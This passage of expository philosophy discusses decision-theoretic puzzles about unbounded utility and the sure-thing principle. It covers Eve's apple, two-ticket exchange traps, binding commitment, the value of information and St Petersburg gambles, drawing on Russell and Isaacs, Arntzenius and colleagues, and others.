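Eve's situation is worse if she has to decide about the pieces one at a time. Suppose she can't commit herself in advance and is sure that taking one piece won't affect her later choices. Taking the next piece is then always better than refusing it. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece, even though she loses her place in the Garden as a result. To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. No adviser can influence the others, so each should recommend taking the piece, even though they all want what is best for her. On this view, Eve is rational but loses because she can't bind herself to a plan.

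They apply the same reasoning to a game with only two decisions. There are two tickets, each worth a power of 2 in dollars, and one is always worth twice as much as the other. Their values are random. If either ticket is worth more than $1, the other is worth twice as much with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7, so on average it is worth 8/7 as much. If a ticket is worth $1, the other is worth $2. A player learns the value of ticket A and may pay a cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. The organisers then erase the player's memory of A's value, reveal the value of B and offer the opposite exchange for another cent.

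Suppose A is worth $4 and B is worth $8. The player expects to gain about 57 cents from the first exchange and about $1.14 from the second, so they pay both times. They actually gain $4, then lose $4, and end up 2 cents poorer. Arntzenius and his colleagues see no mistake in either decision. A player who could make a binding commitment would commit to refusing both exchanges.

Russell and Isaacs accept part of this defence. Eve isn't to blame for choosing a plan that is worse than another, because every plan available to her is worse than some other. The same is true of McGee's bets. But Lin has only three plans, and the one she follows is certain to turn out worse than staying at home, which is not certain to turn out worse than anything else.

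The appeal to binding applies to Lin, but Russell and Isaacs reply that it has nothing to do with infinity. People who violate the finite sure-thing principle can also fall into traps, and can also claim that each decision was reasonable and that they only lacked a way to commit themselves. Anyone who excuses Lin for this reason therefore loses one of the main arguments for the finite principle. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. For example, it seems to excuse people with circular preferences, who could avoid paying to return to where they started if they could commit to stopping one trade earlier.

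Arntzenius and his colleagues acknowledge another strange consequence. Someone who holds one of the two tickets can choose what to prefer by choosing which ticket's value to learn. If they learn the value of their own ticket, they will want to switch, and if they learn the value of the other one, they will want to keep their own.

### Which arguments carry over

The argument from Lin's losses carries over to infinitely many cases because it depends only on a rule against choosing a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another, when no plan is sure to beat that other one. It doesn't matter how many things a person might learn along the way. Russell and Isaacs add that questions with infinitely many possible answers are normal. For example, before someone looks out of the window, no finite list covers everything they might see.

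The value of information provides another argument. I. J. Good proved that, under ideal conditions, someone who maximises expected utility never prefers to make a decision with less information when more is free. People who violate the finite principle sometimes prefer less information, and so does Lin when she pays to prevent the visit.

A related argument concerns advice. Suppose a friend who started with the same beliefs and values as you has since learned something more, and can tell you what to do but not what they learned. It seems that you should follow the advice. But before her trip, Lin would rather commit to swapping than follow the advice of a friend who knows what B pays, because she knows the friend will tell her to keep A. Frank Arntzenius, who had defended unbounded utility with Elga and Hawthorne, later used the example of the friend to argue that rational people can't foresee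 regretting their decisions.

Russell and Isaacs think that two less familiar arguments, one from R. A. Briggs and one from Harsanyi, probably carry over as well. They are less sure about arguments from the long run and from bookmaking. Someone who repeats an ordinary gamble many times can expect their average winnings to approach its expected value, but the average winnings from repeated St Petersburg gambles don't settle to any number. Bookmaking arguments assume that a person who finds each bet in a set acceptable should accept the whole set, and Eve's apple is a good reason to doubt this for infinite sets. So Arntzenius and his colleagues may well be right that McGee's bets don't show unbounded utility to be irrational, but this doesn't help Lin, who makes only two decisions.

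### Whether St Petersburg gambles are an exception

One of Christiano's readers, who is sympathetic to the sure-thing principle, notes that it implies the St Petersburg gamble is better than itself. The reader suggests that the principle shouldn't apply to gambles that are better than all their possible results. The reader also notes that many theories seem to give strange results for the St Petersburg gamble, so a strange result there is weak evidence against any particular theory. Rules developed for finite cases may need adjusting.

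Christiano replies that unbounded utility in both directions is inconsistent with transitivity and a weak principle about mixtures, and that this is worse than having strange consequences. He grants that giving up the weak principle could be called a strange consequence, but he thinks that anyone who gives it up is no longer maximising expected utility. The reader's exception also seems too narrow. The lottery with utilities 1, −2, 7, −14, 31 and so on is not better than all its possible results, because for any given outcome it has some results that are better and some that are worse, but the two ways of pairing its results still conflict.

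Another reader objects that traps like Lin's would be hard to set, because nobody can offer prizes of unlimited size. Russell and Isaacs are less concerned with how much money Lin will lose than with what she would endorse doing in a hypothetical case. The problem can also arise without anyone selling tickets. Suppose a person values worlds in proportion to population and can fund one of two projects. Each would create two billion people with probability 1/2, four billion with probability 1/4 and so on, independently of the other. If a study reveals how many people one project would create, the person will want to fund the other, whatever the number is. They know this before reading the study, but they have no reason yet to prefer either project.

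Russell and Isaacs are still not sure that the countable principles are correct. They discuss an example from Arntzenius and his colleagues in which Methuselah says he would prefer any chance above zero of living longer to a guaranteed dollar, as long as the number of extra years is large enough for that chance. His preferences seem perfectly reasonable to them, and they find similar preferences about saving large numbers of people even harder to reject. But if no finite number of years is infinitely better than a dollar to him, he violates limitedness and can fall into the same traps as Lin. Russell and Isaacs worry that accepting such losses too easily would also undermine the argument for expected utility in finite cases.
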